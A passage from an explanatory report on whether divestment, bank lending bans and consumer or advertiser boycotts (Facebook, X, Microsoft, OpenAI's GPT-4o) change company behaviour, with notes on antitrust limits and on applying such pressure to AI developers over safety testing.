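The response is less than proportional because other investors buy the polluters' shares when they become cheap, which undoes part of the pressure. With these invented numbers, no polluter reforms until more than a fifth of investors take part. Using numbers they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues also estimated a threshold of more than 20 percent. At the time, green investors held at most 10 percent of funds.

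### How much dearer capital becomes

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, finance professors at Stanford and Wharton, derived a formula that needs only four numbers. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, give it as:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ P × V × γ / (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

Strictly, the left-hand side is the increase in the gap between what the targeted ("dirty") companies and the other ("clean") companies must pay for capital. The symbols on the right are:

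- P, the market risk premium, is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, which the authors put at 6 percent a year.
- V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value. The larger it is, the more stock the remaining investors have to absorb.
- γ is the fraction of investors' wealth that refuses to hold the targets. Dividing it by 1 − γ compares the wealth that has left with the wealth that remains.
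- ρ is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. If it is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and investors will swap one for the other without any discount.

The authors counted a company as dirty if it was in a broad index of US shares but not in FTSE4Good, the version of that index for socially responsible investors. Dirty companies made up 27 percent of the market, their correlation with the clean ones was 0.93, and about 2 percent of mutual fund money was in socially responsible funds. The calculation is 6% × 0.27 × (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²), which comes to less than half a basis point. They also tried other assumptions:

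| Assumptions | γ | V | ρ | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| Highest industry estimate of socially responsible money | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| Only shares that no socially conscious fund holds count as dirty | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

None of these would stop the oil project above, which needed a rise of 50 basis points. With the baseline values of V and ρ, investors holding about 70 percent of all wealth would have to divest to stop it. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), summarizing their work in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, write that investors who make up over 80 percent of the market would have to divest to have a significant effect.

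Targeting a single company does not help much. Its returns are harder to replace than a whole group's, but other investors have much less stock to absorb. The simplified formula above assumes that the targets are about as volatile as the market. For other targets, the full formula multiplies the result by the variance of their returns divided by the market's. If a company makes up 1 percent of the market, is twice as volatile as the market (four times the variance) and has a correlation of 0.5 with other shares, a 2 percent divestment raises its cost of capital by 0.37 basis points.

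To check the theory, Berk and van Binsbergen measured how share prices changed when companies joined or left FTSE4Good between 2002 and 2021. The largest social index fund follows a version of this index, so it has to buy shares in companies that join and sell shares in those that leave. Joining raised a company's share price by an average of 0.24 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the fund held only about $12 billion in 2021, in a stock market worth $50 trillion. The test confirms that small shifts of money have small effects, as Teoh, Welch and Wazzan had found for South Africa, but it cannot show what a much larger shift would do.

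Other research suggests that investors demand higher returns from companies that many investors avoid. In 2009 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies had earned higher returns than comparable shares. Patrick Bolton and Kacperczyk later found the same for companies with high carbon emissions. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) lists nine recent studies suggesting that investors with climate concerns have already changed companies' cost of capital, but calls that conclusion contentious.

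A return premium fits the theory, because investors who buy a shunned share cheaply earn more on it. But it could also compensate investors for the risk of lawsuits or carbon taxes, which these companies would face even if nobody divested. The premium also doesn't appear everywhere: Cojoianu and colleagues cite a study of US portfolios between 1927 and 2016 in which leaving out fossil fuel companies did not reduce performance. The premium may be real for some shares, but there is no good evidence that divestment has produced one anywhere near large enough to stop a project like the one above.

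### Stigma

Many supporters of divestment never expected the share sales themselves to harm fossil fuel companies. In a 2013 report for Oxford University's Smith School, Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury accepted that universities and public pension funds own too little of the industry to affect it much by selling. They thought stigma was the real threat. According to Nichols's summary in *Fossil fuel companies cannot afford to ignore divestment trend*, they warned that the reputational damage to carbon-intensive companies could be huge.

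Stigma damages a company's reputation, and the company can lose recruits, business partners and the goodwill of regulators as a result. The prospect of new laws also makes its future profits less certain, so investors will pay less for its shares. Ansar and colleagues reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and South Africa, and found that almost all had helped bring about restrictive legislation. Stigma raises R in the inequality L + R > C, even when the investors who divest own only a small part of the stock market.

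Divestment suits this well because it keeps producing news. Broccardo and colleagues, who otherwise favour voting over selling, concede that reporters cover a shareholder vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes. A divestment campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins. This fits King's finding that the amount of press coverage predicts concessions better than lost sales do.

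The best statistical evidence for stigma comes from data on how much money oil and gas companies raise. Cojoianu and colleagues gathered 19,057 share issues, bond issues and large bank loans in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. They compared the total raised in each country with the assets that institutions there had, by the previous year, pledged to divest, controlling for oil production, the industry's revenue, environmental policy and other differences. A 1 percent higher level of pledges was associated with 0.11 percent less fundraising. For Britain in 2015, another $1 billion of pledges would have been associated with about $350 million less fundraising, in an industry that raised $16.5 billion in an average year.

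The pledging institutions cannot have withdrawn that much themselves. If oil and gas made up 5 percent of their funds, another $1 billion of pledges would lead them to sell $50 million of holdings, mostly existing shares, whose sale takes no money from the company. Pledges by banks, insurers and pension funds also had no significant association with fundraising, while pledges by charities, churches, governments and other non-financial institutions did. This would be odd if pledges worked mainly by withdrawing money, but it makes sense if banks take them as a sign that the industry has become disreputable. Growing public hostility to oil could also cause both the pledges and the drop in lending, and a comparison of countries cannot fully rule that out.

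Whatever the cause, some of the lending moved elsewhere. The final version of the study, *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2021), found that banks in countries with high divestment pledges and strict environmental policies provided more finance to oil and gas companies abroad. The industry's worldwide fundraising also tripled, from $234 billion in 2000 to around $700 billion in 2015.

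Campaigners claim larger effects. C40, a network of large cities, says in a divestment guide (2021) that oil companies have begun to admit that the movement raises their costs and limits their access to capital, and that credit rating agencies take it into account. Companies have reasons to exaggerate a threat when they write about risks for investors, but little reason to invent one. C40 also notes that oil and gas companies' share of the stock market's value had fallen from 28 percent to 2.7 percent. Weak profits and the growth of technology companies probably explain most of the fall. The fall also makes selling the shares less effective by Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, because V is smaller.

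### Banks that stopped lending to coal

Shares are a minor source of new money for the fossil fuel industry. Cojoianu and colleagues found that between 2000 and 2015, oil and gas companies raised 64 percent of their funds from bank loans, 26 percent from bonds and only 10 percent from new shares. A campaign that reaches the banks therefore affects much more of the industry's funding than one that reaches only shareholders.

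Coal provides the clearest test. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, collected 126 coal policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. They scored each policy by the fraction of coal deals on a standard list that it would forbid. MUFG, a Japanese bank that ruled out only mountaintop-removal mining and new coal power plants, scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93 because its policy also phased out lending to companies that earn much of their revenue from coal.

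They then calculated how exposed each coal company was to these policies, using the banks that had financed it between 2009 and 2013:

exposure = sum over its banks of (bank's share of the company's past financing × strength of the bank's policy)

A company that raised 60 percent of its money through a bank with a score of 0.93 and the rest through one with a score of 0.14 would have an exposure of 0.61. Companies had chosen these banks before the policies existed, so differences in exposure were partly due to luck. Green and Vallee compared 486 coal companies, allowing for differences between countries and between large and small firms in each year.

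A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced a company's annual borrowing by about 20 percent. The effect was stronger for small companies and those that did little besides coal. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies made up the difference by forming relationships with other banks or issuing shares. After 2015, a coal-fired power plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41 percent more likely to close in any given year. The published *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimates that the policies have prevented 0.62 gigatons of emissions, down from one gigaton in the 2024 draft.

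The evidence mostly points against the idea that banks simply gave up on customers who were already in decline. The more exposed companies had not been borrowing less before the policies began. When one company dealt with several banks in the same year, its borrowing fell most at those with the strictest policies, which a general fall in its need for money would not explain.

A bank's refusal to lend is harder to get around than a share sale. A refusal leaves the borrower short of cash, as South Africa was in 1985. A new bank knows less about a company than its regular lender does, so it has to spend time finding out whether the company is sound, and it may suspect that the old bank left for a good reason. Only a limited number of banks lend in a given country or industry, while a large company's shares have millions of possible buyers, who can see the price and buy in seconds.

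The number of lenders who leave also matters. Banks that adopted coal policies had previously provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt, whereas in Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline, investors with only 2 percent of wealth avoid dirty shares. When few banks leave, borrowers can find others. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US government campaign that pushed banks to drop certain businesses, which found that the affected companies fully replaced their lenders. They also cite research showing that earlier bank policies against mountaintop mining had no effect, apparently because the banks did not follow them. Banks that made only broad climate commitments did not reduce their fossil fuel lending more than other banks did.

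Coal was also an unusually vulnerable target because mines and power plants cost a lot to build and take decades to pay for themselves. A company that can fund its investment from its own profits depends much less on banks. Even in coal, the pressure took time to build. The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, called its banking relationships strong in 2020, but by 2023 he was saying that it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

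Since then, some large institutions have retreated. In late 2023, Bank of America replaced its ban on financing new coal mines, coal power plants and Arctic drilling with case-by-case review. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with climate goals. The alliance closed later in 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar group for investors in January 2025. Leaving an alliance does not by itself cancel a bank's coal policy. Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, so their results cannot show whether coal companies will find it easier to borrow again, or whether plants that would have closed will stay open.

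### What polluters do when money is short

A higher cost of capital does not necessarily make a company behave better. In a 2026 version of their paper, Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue conclude that when financing costs rise, the most polluting companies emit more per unit of output, while the cleanest companies hardly change.

They explain this by timing. Suppose a cement maker can spend $100 million in one of two ways. Expanding its dirty plant would return $112 million after one year, and building a cleaner one would return $154 million after five. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, the cleaner plant is worth slightly more in today's money ($104.8 million against $103.7 million). At 10 percent, it is worth only $95.6 million, less than it costs to build, while the expansion is still worth $101.8 million. The company then chooses the expansion, because a higher cost of capital reduces the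 value of later returns more.

To test this, Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by emissions. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average company in the cleanest. They looked at what happened after good and bad years for a company's industry, leaving out the company's own returns so that its choices could not drive the result. They also used three measures intended to separate changes in the cost of capital from changes in business prospects. One relied on shifts in investors' demand for dividends, because capital becomes cheaper for companies that pay large dividends when that demand rises. The dirtiest companies became cleaner when capital became cheaper and dirtier when it became more expensive.

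Clean companies have few emissions left to cut. Hartzmark and Shue contrast Travelers, an insurer that emitted 33,477 tons of carbon in 2021, with Martin Marietta, a maker of building materials that emitted about 5.1 million. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than cutting Martin Marietta's by 1 percent. Yet investors often reward percentage reductions, and Hartzmark and Shue find that investors reward clean companies more than dirty ones even for the same percentage.

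This finding can be consistent with Green and Vallee's finding that cutting off funding for coal reduced emissions, because the two studies measure different things. A company that loses its funding may pollute more for each ton it produces and still pollute less in total, because it produces less or closes plants. A coal plant also has fewer ways to become clean than a cement works. Hartzmark and Shue assume that companies respond to divestment as they do to other rises in financing costs, but a company that knows it can regain its investors by cleaning up has a reason to do so that it would not have in an ordinary downturn. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that their results do not prove that divestment does harm overall.

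An AI developer could face the same timing problem. Safety testing costs money now, and much of the benefit comes later or goes to other people. If campaigners raised the developer's cost of capital without offering a way to lower it again, the developer might cut safety testing first.

### Selling or voting

An investor who keeps a share can vote. In Broccardo and colleagues' model, a company can avoid causing harm h to the public by spending d. Each investor gives the welfare of other people a weight λ, from 0 for someone completely selfish to 1 for someone who values others' money as much as their own. A shareholder who owns a small fraction s of the company votes for the cleanup if

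λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The left-hand side is how much this shareholder values the cleanup's benefit to everyone else, and the right-hand side is what the cleanup costs the shareholder. When s is tiny, this cost is close to zero, so anyone with a λ even slightly above zero votes for the cleanup if h is greater than d. If most shareholders are like this, the vote produces the best result for society.

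In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million to burn the toxic waste it was releasing into the Ohio River. It kept releasing the waste, which did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of the company and would have paid $3.8 million of the cost, so under the model they would have voted to burn the waste only if λ was above about 0.01. Someone with $500,000 spread over the whole US stock market would have paid 19 cents.

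Selling demands much more commitment than voting. Investors who divest give up the higher returns on shares in dirty companies, while selfish investors buy those shares and offset part of the effect. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless the most public-spirited investors had a λ of at least 0.04, and some companies would stay dirty unless everyone did. A vote avoids this problem because the majority's decision makes all shareholders pay, including those who voted against it.

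The result depends on strong assumptions. The vote has to be binding, and most of the voting power must belong to people who care at least a little about the harm. They also need to know how large the harm is and what preventing it would cost, which managers usually know better. Most people own shares through funds, so the funds have to vote as their customers would want. If most shareholders are completely selfish, voting achieves nothing when a cleanup is costly to them, and divestment does at least as well. Divestment can also do harm by pushing companies into a cleanup that costs more than the damage it prevents.

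In practice, shareholders seldom get a binding vote on such questions. According to figures that Broccardo and colleagues cite, 3 percent of environmental and social shareholder proposals won a majority in 2016, 12 percent in 2020 and 20 percent in the first half of 2021. Support has fallen since. The Church of England spent years pressing the oil companies it held shares in to adopt policies in line with the Paris climate agreement. In 2023 it announced that it would sell its shares because the companies had not changed.

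Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect pressure from shareholder votes can also write protections into the company's charter before they sell any shares. They can require more than a simple majority for important decisions, or give their own shares extra votes. Ordinary shareholders may then all favour a change and still lose the vote.

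## Boycotts of Facebook, X and Microsoft

In 2020 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controlled more than half of the shareholder votes, so campaigners against hate speech on the platform appealed to its advertisers, who supplied nearly all its revenue. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and renamed it X, the company lost a far larger share of its revenue to departing advertisers than Facebook had. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit, under pressure from journalists, employees, boycotters and shareholders.

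Ordinary users find it hard to give up companies of this size. In *Out of Site*, Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) gave members of two boycott campaigns a browser extension that hid or flagged the targeted companies in search results. Some members exempted Amazon. The paper treats #deleteUber as an outlier among online boycotts. That campaign won a public apology and a fund for drivers affected by a change in immigration policy.

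### Facebook: famous brands, little revenue

On 17 June 2020, three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a coalition of civil rights groups called Stop Hate for Profit asked businesses to pause their advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported a count by the activist group Sleeping Giants that more than 1,000 companies had done so by 7 July, including Unilever, Verizon, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. Facebook's shares fell 8 percent on the day Unilever joined, cutting the company's market value by about $56 billion, but they recovered within two weeks.

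The coalition had ten demands. The NAACP, one of its members, put a senior executive with expertise in civil rights at the top of the list. Others included refunds for advertisers whose ads had appeared beside content that Facebook later removed. Over the following year Facebook met several of the demands in part:

| Demand | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| A top-level executive for civil rights | Hired a vice president for civil rights in January 2021, a rank below the one requested |
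| Regular independent audits of hate and misinformation | Agreed to narrower audits, of its controls on where ads appear and of its own enforcement statistics |
| Removal of groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, conspiracies, Holocaust denial, and false claims about vaccines and climate | Banned Holocaust denial and the QAnon conspiracy movement in October 2020, and more false claims about vaccines in 2021, but did not ban climate denial |
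| No more recommendations of such groups | Stopped recommending health groups and political groups |
| No special treatment for politicians | Began labelling some posts that broke its rules, but kept politicians exempt from fact-checking |

The boycott was only one cause of these changes. Facebook agreed to hire the civil rights executive but resisted the other demands when Zuckerberg met the coalition on 7 July, according to The Mary Sue's *Facebook Audit Reveals They’re as Awful for Civil Rights and Democracy*. The next day, auditors Facebook had hired two years earlier published their final report, and they also recommended a civil rights leader, according to Fortune (2020). The later bans followed a bitter election campaign and a pandemic, either of which might have led to them without the boycott.

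A year later, Stop Hate for Profit said its campaign had brought incremental improvements "when nothing else had worked", but no structural change. It thought some of its biggest wins had come from platforms it had not targeted, which wanted to avoid being next. At the end of June 2020, for example, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums and YouTube removed several prominent white supremacists. Some of the improvements at Facebook did not last. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech.

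Facebook could refuse so much because the famous brands provided little of its revenue. It had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small firms, and revenue of $70.7 billion in 2019. Pathmatics, an advertising data company, estimated that the hundred highest-spending brands had contributed $4.2 billion of that, about 6 percent. If all hundred had stopped advertising for the whole of July, Facebook would have lost a twelfth of the $4.2 billion, or $350 million, about half a percent of a year's revenue. Facebook told investors that its hundred largest advertisers provided 16 percent of its revenue. This figure may be higher than the Pathmatics estimate because one advertiser can own many brands. If it is right, a one-month pause by all hundred advertisers would have cost Facebook 1.3 percent of a year's revenue.

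The real loss was smaller still, because Facebook sells its advertising space by auction. In a simplified auction, three advertisers bid $10, $9 and $8 for a slot, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the $10 bidder joins the boycott, Facebook still sells the slot, for $8 instead of $9. Leakage was therefore almost automatic, since small firms that Unilever had been outbidding could now buy the same space for slightly less.

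The technology publication The Information reported that Zuckerberg told employees Facebook would not change its policies "because of a threat to a small percent of our revenue", and that he expected the advertisers back soon. Most had announced a one-month pause. Facebook's revenue from July to September was $21.5 billion, 22 percent more than a year earlier, as the pandemic pushed small businesses to sell online. Facebook responded mostly to pressure on its reputation from press coverage and complaints by its own staff.

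### X: heavy losses and an owner who refused

Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022. He dismissed about half the staff and restored many banned accounts. Dozens of advocacy groups, under the name Stop Toxic Twitter, urged the largest advertisers to stop spending unless he kept and enforced the existing rules against hate and harassment. Many advertisers were already inclined to stop because they did not want their brands to appear beside such content.

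Unlike Facebook, Twitter depended on large brands. It earned about $4.5 billion from advertising in 2021, roughly 90 percent of its revenue. In July 2023 Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. That November he endorsed an antisemitic post, and Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, published screenshots of big companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. IBM, Apple and Disney stopped advertising. Musk accused advertisers who left of blackmail and told them, with an obscenity, not to come back. Bloomberg reported that X expected about $2.5 billion from advertising in 2023, 44 percent less than in 2021.

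X gave advertisers more control over which posts appeared near their ads, and Musk later expressed regret for the antisemitic post. But he kept the looser rules and the restored accounts. The imaginary developer in the first section would have delayed its flagship model if a boycott had cost it more than 18 percent of its revenue. X lost more than twice that share and still refused the main demand.

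The inequality L + R > C assumes that the owner cares only about money. Musk said he had bought Twitter to protect free speech, so giving way on moderation would have meant compromising a goal other than profit. He had taken the company private, which left no public shareholders to object, and he was rich enough to cover its losses. SpaceX, his rocket company, now owns both X and the AI developer xAI. An owner with other sources of money can keep a boycotted business going for as long as he wants.

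### When refusing together breaks the law

X sued Media Matters in November 2023. In August 2024 it sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, and several of its members over the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The federation had launched GARM in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful content. X alleged that the advertisers had used it to withhold billions of dollars illegally. Facebook had offered to work with GARM on an audit during the 2020 boycott, but Stop Hate for Profit dismissed the offer for its lack of detail.

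American law treats boycotts by citizens and boycotts by competing businesses very differently. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, stopped shopping at white-owned businesses to press for desegregation and for jobs, including in the police. The merchants sued and won $1.25 million in the state courts. The Supreme Court overturned the award in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). It held that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, protects a nonviolent boycott for political and social change, even when the organisers intend the merchants to lose money. The merchants could recover only losses caused by violence.

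Judges disagree on how far that protection extends. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law requiring companies with state contracts to certify that they do not boycott Israel. The court reasoned that calling for a boycott is speech, but a company's decision not to buy something usually does not express a message by itself.

The Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, bans businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices, as automatically illegal. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

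In 1983 about a hundred Washington lawyers who defended poor people at public expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within two weeks. The lawyers compared themselves to the residents of Claiborne County, and many people agreed that the old fees were too low for a proper defence. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that they had illegally fixed prices. The residents had wanted equal rights, while the lawyers were competitors who had agreed to withhold their services until they were paid more.

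The X case falls between these precedents. The advertisers were businesses acting partly through a trade body, but they were not asking for more money. In March 2026 Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed X's claims. A private company that sues under antitrust law must show "antitrust injury", or harm caused by reduced competition. She found that X had shown only that its "customers collectively chose X's competitors over X" (quoted in Simpson Thacher 2026, a law firm that represented one defendant).

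Techdirt's *Turns Out That Advertisers Not Wanting To Fund Neo-Nazi-Adjacent Content* reproduces the opinion at length. Boyle explained that the result might have been different if X had alleged that a rival platform organised the boycott to take its business, or if GARM had been a middleman that bought advertising space and kept X away from buyers. She concluded that the advertisers were pursuing their own interests in where their ads appeared, and she barred X from filing the same claims again. In a separate case, she dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble without deciding its merits, as JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reported.

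X appealed, calling the advertisers' conduct "an unusually brazen group boycott" (MediaPost, *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers*, 2026). The US Justice Department supported X's appeal in August (MediaPost, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*, 2026). In *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, Yun (2026) draws on the Trial Lawyers case, in which the lawyers' agreement directly harmed the city that had to pay them, even though the city was their customer, not their competitor. He argues that X likewise should not have to identify a competitor behind the boycott.

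The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks that Boyle treated two separate questions as one. In its view, if buyers with enough combined power agree to shun a seller, the seller's lost revenue is the kind of injury that antitrust law covers. Whether the agreement harmed competition is a different question. The distinction is persuasive, but a court that adopted it might still rule against X on the second question.

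The federation settled in July 2026, promising in a joint statement with X not to revive GARM or create anything similar, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands kept fighting the suit, and by early November they had asked the appeals court to uphold the dismissal, as Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit* reported. The court had not ruled by then.

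The lawsuit had its main practical effect long before any judge assessed it, when the federation closed GARM within days of X's filing. A congressional committee had also investigated GARM. Techdirt, a technology site fiercely critical of Musk, cites reports that X's salespeople threatened to add companies to the suit unless they bought advertising. A company deciding whether to join a boycott has to consider the cost of defending itself, even if it expects to win.

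### The FTC and the advertising agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, began its own campaign against advertiser boycotts. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, agreed with an investor's complaint about the boycott of X and said that a "concerted refusal to deal can violate the antitrust laws", according to Reason (2026). Donald Trump later made Ferguson chairman of the FTC.

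In May 2025 the FTC demanded many internal documents from Media Matters. Courts had already blocked similar demands from the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri as probable retaliation for the group's speech, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court. In August a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand too, finding that the agency had probably acted with "retaliatory animus", and the appeals court let that order stand in October, according to Media Matters.

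The FTC did better against the agencies that buy advertising space for other companies. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed with eight states on 15 April, accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of agreeing with their rivals on a common "brand safety floor". Websites that the agencies judged to carry misinformation fell below the floor and risked losing all advertising. The six largest agencies handled $81 billion, or 52 percent, of the $155 billion that advertisers spent through American media in 2023.

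The legal theory differs from X's. Agencies compete for clients partly by offering better or cheaper ways to avoid unsuitable websites. The complaint alleges that they stopped competing on that service when they adopted a single standard, which harmed their own clients. It quotes an executive of their trade association, who said that on safety the agencies "have to put competition aside". That remark is damaging evidence in an antitrust case, though it probably sounded responsible to the people involved.

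All three agencies settled, and a court approved the orders. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar one in 2025, and Havas, the last of the six, followed later in 2026, according to the FTC. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets out what WPP may do for the next ten years:

- It may not agree with other agencies to restrict business with a publisher because of its news or political content.
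- It may not choose where ads go by political viewpoint, by journalistic standards that outsiders have set, or by commitment to diversity.
- It may use an exclusion list based on any of these if a client expressly asks for one, but may not offer that list to another client.
- It may still make everyday business decisions by itself.

WPP admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tested the FTC's theory, so the orders bind the agencies but do not settle the law for anyone else. The law firm Proskauer calls their terms unusually prescriptive. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters the day after filing the complaint and told the court that the settlements had resolved the matter. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the FTC also dropped its demands to two organisations that rate news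 sites.

### Refusing an AI supplier jointly

These cases give a rough guide for companies that want to stop buying from an AI developer over its safety practices. *Claiborne Hardware* protects individuals who cancel their subscriptions in protest and groups that urge them to do so. A single company can normally choose its suppliers for any reason, but competitors that agree to boycott a supplier can face legal liability.

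Suppose five large banks promise one another not to buy from a developer until it lets outside experts test its models. If they also demanded lower prices, they would look much like the Washington lawyers, and a court would probably condemn the agreement without much inquiry. They would have a better case if they demanded only the testing, because they would gain no discount and a court would be more likely to weigh the agreement's effects. It would then ask how much of the developer's market the banks controlled. An enterprise boycott therefore becomes legally riskier as it grows large enough to work.

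If Boyle's ruling survives the appeal, it would help the banks in a suit by the developer. It would help much less against the FTC, which does not have to prove antitrust injury. The commission could argue, as it did against the advertising agencies, that companies should compete in judging suppliers rather than agree on one standard. The banks could reply that they sell loans and do not compete by offering their customers AI safety assessments.

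It would be safer for an independent organisation to publish the tests it thinks every developer should pass and name the developers that fail. Each bank could then decide for itself, without asking the others for a promise or giving one. X's own complaint included messages in which GARM's leader had told members that advertising decisions were theirs alone. Companies can also lobby jointly for a law that requires the tests, since the First Amendment protects petitions to the government even when competitors make them together.

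A boycott is weaker if each bank decides separately. Each may wait for the others to move, because a bank that gives up a good model alone is at a disadvantage to rivals that keep using it. A binding promise would solve that problem, but it is the part of the plan most likely to break the law.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The campaign against Microsoft put pressure on the company through employees and shareholders as well as consumers. Employees organised as No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud computing service, wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025, and the company fired two of them. That month the Palestinian-led Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement made Microsoft a priority target and asked people to give up its Xbox games. That summer more than 60 shareholders,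 together holding about $80 million of stock, filed a proposal for a report on how the company checks whether customers misuse its technology.

These efforts had not achieved their main demand. In May 2025 Microsoft said that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

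On 6 August the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls, with much of the material held in a data centre in the Netherlands. Nine days later Microsoft ordered a new review by an outside law firm, which found evidence supporting parts of the story. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, and he thanked the *Guardian* for its reporting.

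Microsoft refused the campaign's larger demand and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. It also fired more employees after protesters occupied Smith's office in August. By the standard of the boycott studies, Microsoft still made a concession, because it met part of what the campaign wanted.

The timing suggests that the press investigation was the immediate cause. The change came within two months of the investigation, while the earlier protests, boycott call and shareholder proposal had not produced it. The consumer boycott probably mattered least. Microsoft's revenue from July to September 2025 was 18 percent higher than a year earlier, and only a small part of it comes from Xbox customers. The shareholders owned about 0.002 percent of the company, and their proposal did not come to a vote until December, when it failed.

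Employees had more influence than the failure of their main demand suggests. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. The protests also kept the issue in the news and threatened to hurt recruitment and morale. In Hirschman's terms, staff had a form of voice that customers lacked, because they could supply evidence. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether the company would have responded to the same story as quickly without the protests.

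The claim was also narrow enough to check. Microsoft's terms of service already forbade customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so campaigners only had to show that one customer was breaking that rule. They did not have to persuade the company to adopt a new principle or take a position on the war. Microsoft could test much of the allegation against its own business records, including what the unit had bought and where, without reading the unit's stored data. If it had confirmed the breach and done nothing, other customers would have had reason to doubt its privacy promises.

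Microsoft also had little revenue to lose by conceding. The *Guardian* had earlier reported that the Israeli military bought at least $10 million of engineering support from the company in the first months of the Gaza war. Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025 was $282 billion. Even if its entire business with the military were worth $1 billion, a hundred times the reported figure, that would be about 0.4 percent of revenue, and Microsoft gave up only part of that business.

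Critics could make a similar claim about an AI developer that published a promise to run certain tests before each release and then skipped one. They would need evidence, which would probably have to come from an employee. But if running the skipped test meant delaying a major model, the remedy would usually cost far more than Microsoft's did.

A customer that one company cuts off can also move to another. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The surveillance could therefore continue even though Microsoft had enforced its own rule.

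## The users who made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o

Consumers had little to do with Microsoft's decision to cut off Unit 8200. But seven weeks earlier, in August 2025, OpenAI's customers had pressured the company into restoring GPT-4o about a day after removing it from ChatGPT. Critics already considered the model less safe than its replacement, and families later blamed it in lawsuits over suicides. A second campaign failed to save GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it for good six months after bringing it back.

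### Removal and return

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other older models, so that users would no longer have to choose from a confusing menu. Existing conversations opened in GPT-5. Individual users got no notice, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. According to OpenAI's guidance, however, organisations on the Team plan could keep the old models for 60 days, and Enterprise administrators could switch them back on.

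Users protested on Reddit and X. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to support it. Free users did not get it back, but by 12 August everyone with a paid plan had, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

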